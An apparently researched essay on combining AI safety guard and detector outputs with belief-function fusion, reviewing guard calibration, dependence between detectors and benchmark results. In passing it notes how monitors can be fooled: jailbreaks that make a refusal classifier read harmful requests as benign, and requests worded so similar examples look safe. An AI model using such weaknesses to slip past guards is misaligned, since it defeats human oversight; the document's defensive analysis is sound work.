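A flag from Llama-3.1-8B provides almost no evidence, since the model flags nearly everything. The flag becomes (0.08, 0, 0.92), which is close to having no output from the detector, however confident the model was. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy of 68% gives a single α of 0.36, which is about right when the model passes an item but far too low when it flags one.

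### Reliability depends on the input

Error rates are useful only if they carry over to new traffic, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of guard calibration, covered nine guard models and twelve benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies. Most guards were overconfident, and several gave more than half their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

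The averages hid large differences between benchmarks. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9% on one set of requests and 68% on another. Its error on replies ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which language model had written them. A guard's confidence can also be unreliable when most of its verdicts are correct. On jailbreak prompts, which attackers design to get around safety training, the guard WildGuard had a very good F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

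Newer guards have the same problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen guards in *Safety Reconstructed*, using seven datasets that none of the comparisons used for tuning. Average calibration error ranged from 8.75%, for their own guard, to 25.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones because the datasets differ. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had an error of 3% on one set of replies and 27% on one set of requests. A small Granite Guardian model had errors ranging from 3% to 65%, with the higher figure on harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a mosquito.

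Temperature scaling easily corrects some overconfidence by dividing every logit by one number, T, chosen on labelled data. Hu found that the best T for six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and that this correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A logit of +4 nominally corresponds to a probability of 0.98, but scaling lowers that probability to 0.81 with T = 2.7 and 0.61 with T = 9. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* was much better calibrated before scaling, with an error of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

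However, temperature scaling leaves a logit of 0 at 0 whatever T is, so it cannot separate a lack of evidence from evenly mixed evidence. Contextual calibration comes closer to measuring the case where there is no evidence. *UniGuard* describes a procedure in which an engineer gives the guard an input with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, records which verdict its scores favour, and rescales its scores on real inputs to remove that bias. Liu and colleagues found this especially effective for classifying requests when no labelled data were available. But a guard may behave quite differently on a long request that it cannot interpret than on an empty input.

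Even the ranking of detectors changes with the input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model processes. Fine-tuned neural networks did best overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies was unexpectedly competitive on a test whose benign prompts contained words typical of attacks. If a service used the ordinary test to set a fixed α for each detector, it would rely on the wrong detector for some traffic.

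Estimating α separately for each exchange would be better. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tried this with a second model that reads the input and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The study used thirteen datasets and always tested the second model on one from which it had seen no examples. The baseline trusted every verdict, so it was right as often as the guard.

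| Guard | Always trusting the guard | Best second model | Datasets on which the second model helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The gains are large on average but unreliable for any particular kind of input. The best second model was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, but it returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so its output does not give a value for α. Smaller fine-tuned models output probabilities, but their calibration could deteriorate on unfamiliar datasets. I also doubt that GPT-5.4 was specifically estimating the guard's reliability. It read the same input, so it may have judged the input itself and compared its answer with the guard's. In that case it is another detector, and using its answer both to discount the guard and as a separate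 report would count its evidence twice.

### Counting similar examples

A service can also look up labelled exchanges that resemble the new one and apply the counting formulas of subjective logic to their labels. A request with no close matches then gets (0, 0, 1), with all its mass on ignorance, while a request with many close matches split evenly between the labels gets a small ignorance mass. No transformation of the detector's score can make this distinction. Denœux proposed a related method in 1995, in which each labelled neighbour contributes less mass the farther it is from the new case.

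The examples must be similar in content, not only in score. Suppose a detector outputs 0.5 for every request in a language it cannot process, and reviewers find that half of 1,000 such requests are harmful. Counting by score gives (0.499, 0.499, 0.002), which suggests that almost no evidence is missing. The counts do show how often a score of 0.5 goes with harm, but the detector has extracted no information from the request it is scoring.

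Some calibration methods return an interval instead of a single probability. Venn–Abers calibration, developed by Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej, fits a rising curve from scores to probabilities twice, first treating the new exchange as benign and then as harmful. The two curves give a lower and an upper probability that the exchange is harmful. We can treat the lower probability as the belief in "harmful" and the upper probability as the plausibility of "harmful", so the width of the interval is the ignorance mass.

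A simplified version shows how this relates to counting. If k of n comparable exchanges were harmful, adding the new one as benign gives a rate of k/(n + 1), and adding it as harmful gives (k + 1)/(n + 1). The resulting triple is

(k/(n + 1), (n − k)/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1))

which is the subjective-logic formula with a prior weight of 1 instead of 2. The interval method therefore has the same weakness when it groups exchanges by score: the interval becomes narrow wherever labelled scores are plentiful, including scores that come from a detector with no relevant knowledge.

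Using similarity of content requires a difficult choice about how close an example must be to count. A wide radius finds many examples but includes irrelevant ones, while a narrow radius makes almost everything look unfamiliar. An attacker may also be able to word a harmful request so that its nearest neighbours are benign.

### Networks that output evidence

Evidential deep learning trains the detector itself to estimate how much evidence it has. Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced the best-known version in their 2018 paper, *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, zero or more, instead of a probability. The counting formulas then turn these amounts into an opinion.

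Training is difficult because the labels record whether an exchange was harmful, not how much evidence a detector should have. The network has to learn that amount from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A common loss has two parts. The first penalises the network when its Beta distribution favours the wrong label. The second, multiplied by a setting λ, penalises the network for moving away from the flat distribution, which represents no evidence.

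For this form, we can work out exactly what a sufficiently flexible network learns. If a share η of some type of request is harmful, the loss is lowest when

evidence for harmful = η / λ

evidence for benign = (1 − η) / λ

The total evidence is 1/λ, whatever the number of training examples, so with λ = 0.1 it is always 10. The network outputs (0.83, 0, 0.17) for a type of request that is always harmful and (0.42, 0.42, 0.17) for an even mix, whether it was trained on a hundred such requests or a million. If the engineer changes λ to 0.01, the ignorance mass falls from 0.17 to 0.02 on the same data. Without the second part, the best amount of evidence is infinite.

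Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman made the general form of this criticism in 2022, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They showed that such losses do not reward a network for representing its own lack of knowledge faithfully. In 2024, Jürgens and colleagues compared the learned uncertainty with how much predictions vary when the network is retrained on newly drawn data, and found that the two did not match. The same year, Shen and colleagues showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that for a wide class of these methods the reported uncertainty does not disappear even with unlimited data.

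The best defence of these networks is that they can perform well in practice at tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues accept this and suggest interpreting the networks as detectors of unfamiliarity. The formula above does not apply to a type of request that never appeared in training, and the network may well output little evidence for it, but the loss does not guarantee this unless training includes examples of unfamiliar inputs. Another response, R-EDL (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024), turns the prior weight in the counting formulas into a setting that engineers tune. This can improve results, but it also implies that the absolute amount of evidence is partly a matter of choice.

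This criticism matters more for fusion than for a detector that works alone. A service can rank exchanges from familiar to unfamiliar using only the order of the ignorance masses, but cumulative fusion also depends on their size. A detector trained with λ = 0.01 would therefore have ten times the influence of an otherwise identical one trained with λ = 0.1. A service should rescale such detectors' evidence against measured errors before fusing them.

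### When detectors answer different questions

Masses that are good for one question can be wrong for another. A refusal classifier reports whether the model refused, and we can use that report to judge whether the request was harmful only by considering how often the model refuses harmful and benign requests. To convert the report into masses about harmfulness, we need the probability of getting that report for a harmful request and for a benign one, as in one of Haenni and Hartmann's models.

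Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 4% of benign ones. The refusal classifier recognises 95% of refusals and mistakes 2% of other replies for refusals. Then

P("refused" | harmful request) = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.764

P("refused" | benign request) = 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.057

A report of "refused" has a likelihood ratio of about 13.4, so it becomes (0.925, 0, 0.075) for whether the request was harmful. A report of "not refused" puts a mass of about 0.75 on benign.

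These numbers depend on the model as much as on the classifier. If the model refuses 30% of benign computer security requests, the ratio falls to 2.6 and the harmful mass to 0.61. If a jailbreak lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests to 4%, both probabilities are 0.057 and the report should be (0, 0, 1). A service that kept the old mapping would then treat every successful jailbreak as evidence that the request was benign.

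The mapping also changes direction with the question. If we ask whether the exchange as a whole is harmful, a refusal is strong evidence for "benign", because a refused request normally does no harm, even though the same report supports "harmful" on the other frame.

Some detectors that are asked to judge a reply are also influenced by the request. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies and paired each one with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judges only the reply should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe request, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31. The rates for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for requests and replies, barely changed. Combining a reply guard that is influenced by the request with a request guard counts some of the same evidence twice.

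### The same evidence, counted many times

Suppose a service runs ten copies of a detector that reports (0.6, 0, 0.4). Together, the copies provide no more evidence than one of them, but Dempster's rule treats them as ten independent sources. It multiplies their ignorance masses to get 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, which leaves a mass of 0.9999 on "harmful". Cumulative fusion gives 0.94, which is less extreme but still too high.

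Real detectors are rarely exact copies, and judging whether their evidence is distinct requires knowing where it came from. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, gives the example of a doctor who takes two X-rays in one session in case the first is blurred. The X-rays are separate measurements but the same evidence. An X-ray and a laboratory test are distinct evidence, because each could reveal something the other could not. By this standard, two guards with different designs may still be dependent if they were trained on the same labels. Lek and colleagues' guard, for instance, was trained partly on a collection released with WildGuard.

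Identical reports do not prove dependence either. In another of Daniel's examples, a forecast, a postcard and a newspaper photograph all indicate that it was sunny in Brest on 1 April 1910. They may lead to the same masses, but they are three distinct pieces of evidence. Ten reports of (0.6, 0, 0.4) could thus justify a mass of 0.6 if they all repeat the same evidence, or of 0.9999 if each rests on distinct evidence, and we cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

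Denœux's cautious rule is for sources that are reliable but may overlap. It uses the weights of evidence described earlier, where a smaller weight means stronger evidence. With two answers, a report (h, b, u) has the weights

w(H) = u / (h + u) and w(B) = u / (b + u)

For each answer, Dempster's rule multiplies the detectors' weights, while the cautious rule keeps only the smallest. The cautious rule then uses Dempster's rule to combine the remaining item of evidence for "harmful" with the remaining item for "benign". Ten copies of (0.6, 0, 0.4) each have a weight of 0.4 for "harmful", so the smallest is 0.4 and the cautious rule still gives (0.6, 0, 0.4).

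| Reports | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of (0.6, 0, 0.4) | (0.9999, 0, 0.0001) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) |
| Silent case | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) and one silent | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
| Opposed case | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) twice | (0.492, 0.492, 0.017) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) |
| Ten of (0.6, 0, 0.4), one of (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.999, 0.001, 0.0001) | (0.130, 0.783, 0.087) |

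The cautious rule keeps the silent and opposed cases as far apart as Dempster's rule does, and it is also associative. Every report must leave some mass undecided, so the rule cannot combine raw scores treated as complete mass functions.

In the last row, one strong dissenting report overrules ten moderate ones because only one of the ten counts. That is right if the ten are copies, but if they are independent, the service discards almost all of its evidence. Similarly, two independent reports of (0.9, 0, 0.1) combine to 0.9 when they should reach 0.99.

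Most pairs of detectors probably share some evidence and also have some of their own. Suppose two detectors share an item of evidence for "harmful" with weight 0.5, and each also has its own item, with weight 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Their reports then have weights of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Counting each item once gives a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the mass on "harmful" should be 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Dempster's rule counts the shared item twice and gives a mass of 0.94. The cautious rule counts it once but leaves out the second detector's own item, and gives 0.80.

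Denœux tested both effects in a simulation with two classes and ten measurements per case, varying the correlation among nine of the measurements. The unnormalised form of Dempster's rule classified better when there was no correlation, and the cautious rule classified better at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. A rule between the two came second in all three settings. It comes from a family of rules with one adjustable number, s, where s = 0 gives the cautious rule and s = 1 gives ordinary multiplication. The simulation used s = 0.01, at which two reports of (0.6, 0, 0.4) give a harmful mass of about 0.73, compared with 0.60 at s = 0 and 0.84 at s = 1. A service with enough labelled exchanges could test which value of s works best, which seems more sensible to me than assuming complete overlap or none.

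An older proposal, Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, handles dependence by minimizing conflict. It considers every possible joint distribution of two sources' masses, not only the independent one, and picks one with the least conflict. In the opposed case, the two reports put masses of 0.9 on opposite answers. Those masses must overlap by at least 0.8, so the smallest possible conflict is 0.8. Rescaling then gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has no ignorance mass and looks exactly like settled evidence of an even mix.

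Cattaneo's rule is thus a poor choice for our purpose, but the minimum conflict is still a useful measure. With two answers, it is the larger of h₁ + b₂ − 1 and h₂ + b₁ − 1, or zero if both are negative. It is 0.8 in the opposed case, and zero for silent detectors, for agreeing detectors and for two identical reports of an even mix, where κ was 0.50. It also stays at zero if a nearly silent detector puts 0.001 on "benign", the small change that distorted Martin's measure. However, it misses moderate disagreements, such as the one between (0.45, 0, 0.55) and (0, 0.45, 0.55), where it is zero.

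### How independent are different models?

People often use models from several companies to seek independent opinions. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, measured how much variety this adds. Sixteen models from ten families each interpreted fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases, producing 7,082 texts in total. The researchers calculated the Vendi Score, which converts the similarities among a set of texts into an effective number of distinct texts. For sixteen texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are completely dissimilar.

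The average score was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model, so fifteen additional models added only about a quarter of a distinct text. Sixteen texts would score 1.69 if every pair had a similarity of about 0.91.

This result is a reason to be careful about counting models as separate voices, but the study could not measure shared errors, which matter most to a safety service, because its cases had no single correct interpretation. All sixteen models also followed the same template, which probably made their texts more alike. Two perfect safety detectors would always agree and so count as one voice, but their agreement would do no harm. Agreement is dangerous when detectors are wrong about the same exchanges. Vega-Barbas and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, which found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated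 errors, even across companies and designs. If this also holds for safety detectors, replacing weak ones with better ones may make them less independent.

Dependence between detectors can greatly change the fused result. Suppose two detectors each make errors on 10% of harmful exchanges and 10% of benign ones. A single report of "benign" has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and justifies a benign mass of 0.89. If the errors are independent, two such reports have a ratio of 1/81 and justify a mass of 0.988. But if 6% of exchanges of each kind mislead both detectors, the ratio is 0.06/0.86, or about 1/14, and the mass should be 0.93. The second report then adds only about 0.04 to the mass, compared with 0.10 if the errors are independent.

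A service can estimate that 6% from labelled exchanges if it examines harmful and benign ones separately. Detectors that are often right will agree on most traffic, so the correlation between their raw scores reflects both their correct answers and their shared mistakes. A relatively low correlation, such as the one between Anthropic's probe and its text classifier, is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. The estimate also has to include adversarial requests, because an attack that works on one detector may work on others trained on the same data.

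## Experiments comparing belief-function fusion with averaging

Belief-function rules need masses that are hard to obtain, while averaging needs only scores. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether the extra work improves results, mostly on handwriting, speech and images.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every combination rule the same detectors and the same labelled cases for tuning. It separately measures accuracy, calibration, how well the combined output identifies unfamiliar inputs, and how well it identifies contested inputs, on which human reviewers disagree. Unfamiliar inputs are a reasonable stand-in for missing evidence. Contested inputs are a rougher stand-in for conflicting evidence, because reviewers may disagree about a case on which all the detectors agree.

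The comparison must also hold constant the share of cases that each rule leaves undecided. In *Belief function combination*, Trabelsi, Elouedi and Lefèvre combined four standard classifiers on six small datasets, comparing Dempster's rule with Lefèvre and Elouedi's blend of that rule and its unnormalised form. The blend leaves some mass on the empty set. The system left a case undecided whenever that mass passed a threshold, and accuracy counted only the decided cases. On a diabetes dataset, the blend scored between 76% and 84%, depending on the threshold, and Dempster's rule scored 76%.

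This gain comes entirely from declining cases. The blend and Dempster's rule divide the non-empty masses in the same proportions, so they pick the same answer in every case that both decide. For example, suppose a rule gets 76 of 100 cases right. If it declines 20 cases, 10 of which it would have got right, it gets 66 of the remaining 80 right, or 82.5%. A system using Dempster's rule could decline the same 20 cases if it stored the conflict figure with each result.

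Calibration needs to be measured separately because combined beliefs may not match actual frequencies. Lemmer (2013), in *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a 1980s paper later put online, gives the example of an urn of balls with hidden labels a, b and c. One sensor only distinguishes a from the other labels, and another only distinguishes c from the others. If the labels are equally common, the first sensor reports a 1/3 of the time and {b, c} 2/3 of the time, while the second reports {a, b} 2/3 of the time and c 1/3 of the time. Dempster's rule combines these frequencies into beliefs of 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for c, although the true share of each label is 1/3.

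The rule gives wrong results because its calculation has the sensors contradicting each other on one ball in nine, which accurate sensors never do. Lemmer's example also treats frequencies across the whole urn as evidence about one ball, the same mistake that underlies Wang's inconsistency argument. The example therefore shows that nobody should assume fused reports on single exchanges are well calibrated, but it doesn't prove that they are badly calibrated.

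### Early work on combining classifiers

In *Methods of combining multiple classifiers and their applications to handwriting recognition*, Xu, Krzyzak and Suen (1992) derived masses from each classifier's past performance. If a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, wrong on 3% and gives no answer on 2%, its answer gets a mass of 0.95, the other answers together get 0.03, and 0.02 stays undecided. When it gives no answer, all the mass stays undecided, which is written (0, 0, 1) on a two-answer frame.

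The undecided 0.02 is the rate at which the classifier declined other inputs, so it gives no information about the current input. A classifier that always answers would have no ignorance mass. Al-Ani and Deriche (2011) report in *A New Technique for Combining Multiple Classifiers*, a 2002 paper that later went online, that this method did worse than Bayesian combination. They attribute this partly to the method's use of one error rate for all classes.

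Rogova's *Combining the results of several neural network classifiers* (1994) reported 15–30% fewer errors with a Dempster–Shafer method than with the best single classifier, but that figure doesn't measure any advantage over averaging. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) found in *On Combining Classifiers* that the sum rule, which amounts to the linear average, outperformed the other schemes they tried.

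The best of the older benchmarks, *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion* (Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin, 2001), tested belief-function fusion and averaging on the same data. It combined six classifiers on satellite images with six classes, and ten classifiers on speech sounds with two classes. The experiments used 100 to 2,000 training cases, and the results are averages over ten random splits. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the methods.

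| Method | Satellite, 100 cases | Satellite, 2,000 cases | Speech, 100 cases | Speech, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 77.5 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Linear average | 82.6 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Product | 83.0 | 84.5 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Rogova's Dempster–Shafer method | 83.0 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 77.1 |
| Logistic regression on the outputs | 57.2 | 55.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Table of past outcomes | 68.2 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 78.0 |

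Kuncheva and colleagues ranked all their methods on each test and added up the ranks, with a higher total being better. Rogova's Dempster–Shafer method scored 154, the product 158 and the average 131. Dempster–Shafer fusion therefore beat averaging overall, but by small margins. Unlike the average and the product, it also learned from the training cases.

Safety detection usually has two answers, so the speech data are the closer match. With 2,000 cases, Rogova's method beat the average by 1.2 points, but two ordinary trained methods did better still. These were logistic regression and a table of the most common class for each combination of the classifiers' answers, which is a simple learned model of their errors. With only 100 cases, the untrained average beat all three. Logistic regression is not a safe default either, since it failed badly on the satellite images because some classes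 were almost perfectly separable.

Al-Ani and Deriche obtained larger gains by learning the masses. Their method compares a classifier's output with a learned reference output for each class, and leaves more mass undecided when the output is far from every reference. Training adjusts the references and the size of the undecided mass to reduce the squared error of the fused result. On nine kinds of texture, the method averaged 89.8% accuracy across different groups of classifiers, against 84.6% for the linear average and 85.0% for an average weighted by each classifier's past accuracy. On nine classes of speech segment, the figures were 85.2%, 82.3% and 83.1%, in the same order.

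Their method also worked better than averaging when some classifiers were weak. In the two-texture test, the best classifier alone scored 91.1%. Averaging it with four weaker ones, all weighted equally, lowered accuracy to 88.5%, while combining them with learned masses raised it to 92.2%. The comparison did not include a trained alternative such as logistic regression, so the improvement may be due more to the training than to Dempster's rule.

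Some experiments described as Dempster–Shafer assign no mass to ignorance. *Data Classification Using the Dempster-Shafer Method* (Chen, Whitbrook and colleagues, 2014) classified breast tumours from nine measurements. Each measurement v gave "normal" a mass of 1 / (1 + e^(v − t)), where t is a threshold from the training data, and gave "abnormal" the rest. With no mass on ignorance, Dempster's rule adds logits, so the classifier is equivalent to summing t − v over the measurements, and its good accuracy is evidence for a simple linear score.

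None of these studies tested whether the combined output distinguishes missing from conflicting evidence. Rogova's method, as Kuncheva and colleagues implemented it, returns one number per class and no ignorance mass.

### Fusing views that conflict

Since 2021, some researchers working on "multi-view" classification have focused more on conflicting evidence. A view is one source of data about a case, such as a photograph or its caption. The first method in this line of work, Trusted Multi-view Classification (TMC), uses a network to output amounts of evidence for each view, converts these amounts into opinions, and combines the opinions with Dempster's rule.

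*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the same fusion step. In the opposed case, where two confident views contradict each other, fusing them lowers the uncertainty from 0.1 for each view alone to 0.053.

The usual accuracy tables do not isolate the effect of the fusion rule. For example, *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) reports 69.0% for TMC and 55.7% for an earlier evidential network on a set of food photographs with text, but the two systems differ in more than their fusion rule.

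Later methods mostly try to stop conflict from lowering the uncertainty. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) lists one with an aggregation step for conflicting views, one that separates consistent from complementary evidence, and one that discounts unreliable opinions case by case.

Averaging the evidence does not solve the problem. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) proves that the fused uncertainty is then the harmonic mean of the separate ones. In the opposed case that is 0.1, as if nothing were wrong. The paper's remedy is to discount opinions according to how much they conflict, using a measure from Jøsang's book:

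degree of conflict = |P₁ − P₂| · (1 − u₁) · (1 − u₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the projected probabilities of harm. With even base rates, the opposed case scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Silent detectors, agreeing detectors and two identical reports of an even mix all score zero. When one detector reports (0.9, 0, 0.1) and a nearly silent one puts 0.001 on "benign", the score is only 0.0004, whereas Martin's measure rose to 0.32. A moderate disagreement, such as (0.45, 0, 0.55) against (0, 0.45, 0.55), scores 0.09, though the minimum-conflict measure did not detect it.

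This makes it a better alarm than κ for pairs of detectors, but it is less attractive as a discount. If a service multiplied both detectors' masses in the opposed case by 1 − 0.73 and then averaged the evidence, the result would be about (0.12, 0.12, 0.76), which looks mostly like missing evidence.

*Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) compared fusion rules on five multi-view tasks, using the same training and test splits for every rule. The rules included a cautious minimum, a product suited to independent sources, and majority voting. No rule performed best on all five tasks. Two rules with an adjustable setting had the best average accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that the right rule depends on how much evidence the sources share.

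*Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) goes further than most of these methods by keeping mass on sets of classes during fusion, so evidence from one view can narrow a case down to two classes and evidence from another can distinguish between them. This could help identify the type of harm, but it adds nothing when classifying an exchange as harmful or benign, because the only set with more than one answer is the whole frame.

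### Yager's rule and Dempster's rule in one network

*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, which Antonin Sulc published in October 2026, compares the two rules in more detail. His network sorts small photographs into ten classes. A shared image encoder feeds three "evidence heads", small output layers that each produce a mass for every class and an ignorance mass. The network combines the heads' masses one head at a time, either by Yager's rule, which adds the conflict to ignorance, or by Dempster's.

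Sulc trained each method five times from different random starting points. He used seven other image sets, including street numbers and pure noise, to test how well each method detected unfamiliar inputs. The last column gives the average AUROC, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yager's rule | 94.3% | 0.036 | 0.860 ± 0.055 |
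| Energy score from the same heads | 94.3% | 0.036 | 0.863 ± 0.056 |
| Evidential network with no fusion | 94.0% | 0.050 | 0.895 ± 0.031 |
| Dempster's rule | 94.3% | 0.042 | 0.912 ± 0.012 |
| Average of five networks | 94.2% | 0.043 | 0.954 ± 0.002 |

Accuracy hardly differs between the methods. For unfamiliar inputs, the plain ensemble average is clearly best, and its result barely varies between runs. But it has an unfair advantage because it uses five separately trained networks, while the three heads all read the same features. The energy score, a standard warning signal that depends on the size of a network's raw outputs, is a closer comparison because Sulc computed it from the same trained heads. It did as well as the ignorance mass from Yager's rule.

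#### The argument from gradients

Sulc argues for Yager's rule because Dempster's rule can produce very large derivatives during training. A network adjusts its weights in proportion to these derivatives, and they grow with conflict because Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ. If two sources put equal masses on different answers, the largest derivative of Dempster's rule is 1 / (1 − κ), which is 1.33 when κ is 0.25 and about 5,000 when κ is 0.9998. Yager's rule doesn't divide, so its largest derivative never exceeds 1. On 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average κ of 0.75, the gradients of Dempster's rule were seven times as large as those of Yager's rule.

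The mathematics is right, but it made little difference in this experiment. Average conflict (κ) on the test photographs was only 0.022, which makes 1 / (1 − κ) about 1.02. When training with Dempster's rule, Sulc kept 1 − κ from falling below 10⁻⁸, and he argues that the rule's better score depends on this limit. But the limit only has an effect when κ is above 0.99999999, which must be very rare when average conflict is so low.

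The bound also applies only to the fusion step, not to the loss. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the mass on the correct answer, whose derivative has size one over that mass. If two heads each put 0.99 on opposite answers, Yager's rule leaves 0.0099 on the correct one, so the loss still multiplies the gradient by about 100. The bound doesn't matter for a service that combines finished detectors without training them through the fusion rule, because it computes no gradients.

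#### Agreement with human disagreement

To test contested inputs, Sulc used 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. He never gave the network the split of the votes. He measured the rank correlation between the network's ignorance mass and the spread of the votes.

| Signal | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance mass, Yager's rule | 0.278 | 0.346 |
| Ignorance mass, Dempster's rule | 0.263 | – |
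| Entropy of ordinary probabilities | – | 0.390 |
| Energy score | – | 0.346 |

The two rules performed about equally well on photographs, with overlapping error intervals. The language test used 1,514 pairs of sentences, and 100 people judged how the sentences in each pair relate. On this test, plain entropy correlated with human disagreement more strongly than Yager's rule did. All these correlations come from a single training run.

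Sulc emphasises scale rather than ranking. On the most contested tenth of the photographs, the average ignorance mass was 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's, and he thinks only the larger figure can be read as an amount of ignorance. But even 0.044 is very small for the images people disagreed on most, so a service would have to set its threshold from data under either rule.

#### Missing and conflicting evidence in the same number

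The paper also says that its ignorance mass separates absent from conflicting evidence "by construction". Yager's rule does compute a separate term for each, the product of the sources' ignorance masses for absent evidence and κ for conflict, but the network outputs only their sum. That sum is 0.82 both in the opposed case and for a pair of detectors with little evidence and no conflict.

With three or more sources, a service has to multiply the detectors' original ignorance masses and record the conflict separately. If it logs the ignorance product and the conflict only at the last step, it can count earlier conflict as missing evidence. Suppose it combines the opposed pair first, leaving 0.82 on the whole frame, and then adds a silent detector. The product at this second step is 0.82 × 1 and the new conflict is zero, so the service would log all 0.82 as missing evidence. Multiplying the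 original ignorance masses gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01.

Sulc's own explanation is that ambiguous images make the heads disagree, which raises κ and therefore the ignorance mass. If so, the correlation with human disagreement comes from conflict. He tested only the sum, so his results do not show whether the product rises for unfamiliar images and κ for contested ones, as the claim requires.

#### The learned discount and the order of fusion

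The network also had a component meant to learn to discount unreliable heads. To test it, Sulc fed one head badly corrupted features. That head's learned reliability fell to 0.99995, compared with at least 0.99997 for the other two. The damaged head scored lowest, but its influence was practically unchanged, and Sulc reports that the component does not work. He suspects that heads on a shared encoder disagree too little for the network to learn from, and suggests trying the component on independent sources.

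The order of fusion hardly mattered. Changing which head came last moved the output masses by a total of 0.002 on average, and no photograph changed class. On a harder set with 100 classes, where average conflict was 0.144, the masses moved by 0.012. These effects were small because conflict was low. In the earlier example, where two strong detectors disagreed with a third, changing the order under Yager's rule moved the mass on "harmful" from 0.10 to 0.83.

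### Retrieved passages that disagree

Language models provide a test with more serious conflict. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. The documents may contradict each other. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, treat each retrieved passage as a source of evidence. A small language model reads five passages and scores how strongly each one supports each candidate answer. The system converts the scores into masses and fuses them with a rule that moves an adjustable share λ of the conflict to ignorance:

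m(Θ) = m₁(Θ) · m₂(Θ) + λ · κ

The rest goes to the candidate answers in proportion to their unconflicted support. Setting λ to 1 gives Yager's rule. Hossain and colleagues chose the default of 0.6 using separate validation data. A larger language model then answers directly if the final ignorance mass is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher.

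The experiments compared EvidentialRAG with three other systems that used the same documents and the same large model. The main test was a set of questions with ambiguous or contradictory documents. The strongest competitor, Corrective RAG, checks the quality of what it retrieves and tries to fix poor results. It made at least one unsupported claim in 45.3% of responses, compared with 34.8% for EvidentialRAG. EvidentialRAG properly explained the disagreement in 51.2% of conflicting cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. On ordinary questions, the two systems were about equal.

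EvidentialRAG also declined to answer 39.2% of questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG, and a system that declines more often makes fewer claims of any kind. If the responses that decline contain no unsupported claims, the unsupported-claim rate among the remaining answers is 57% for EvidentialRAG and 60% for Corrective RAG, a much smaller gap than across all questions.

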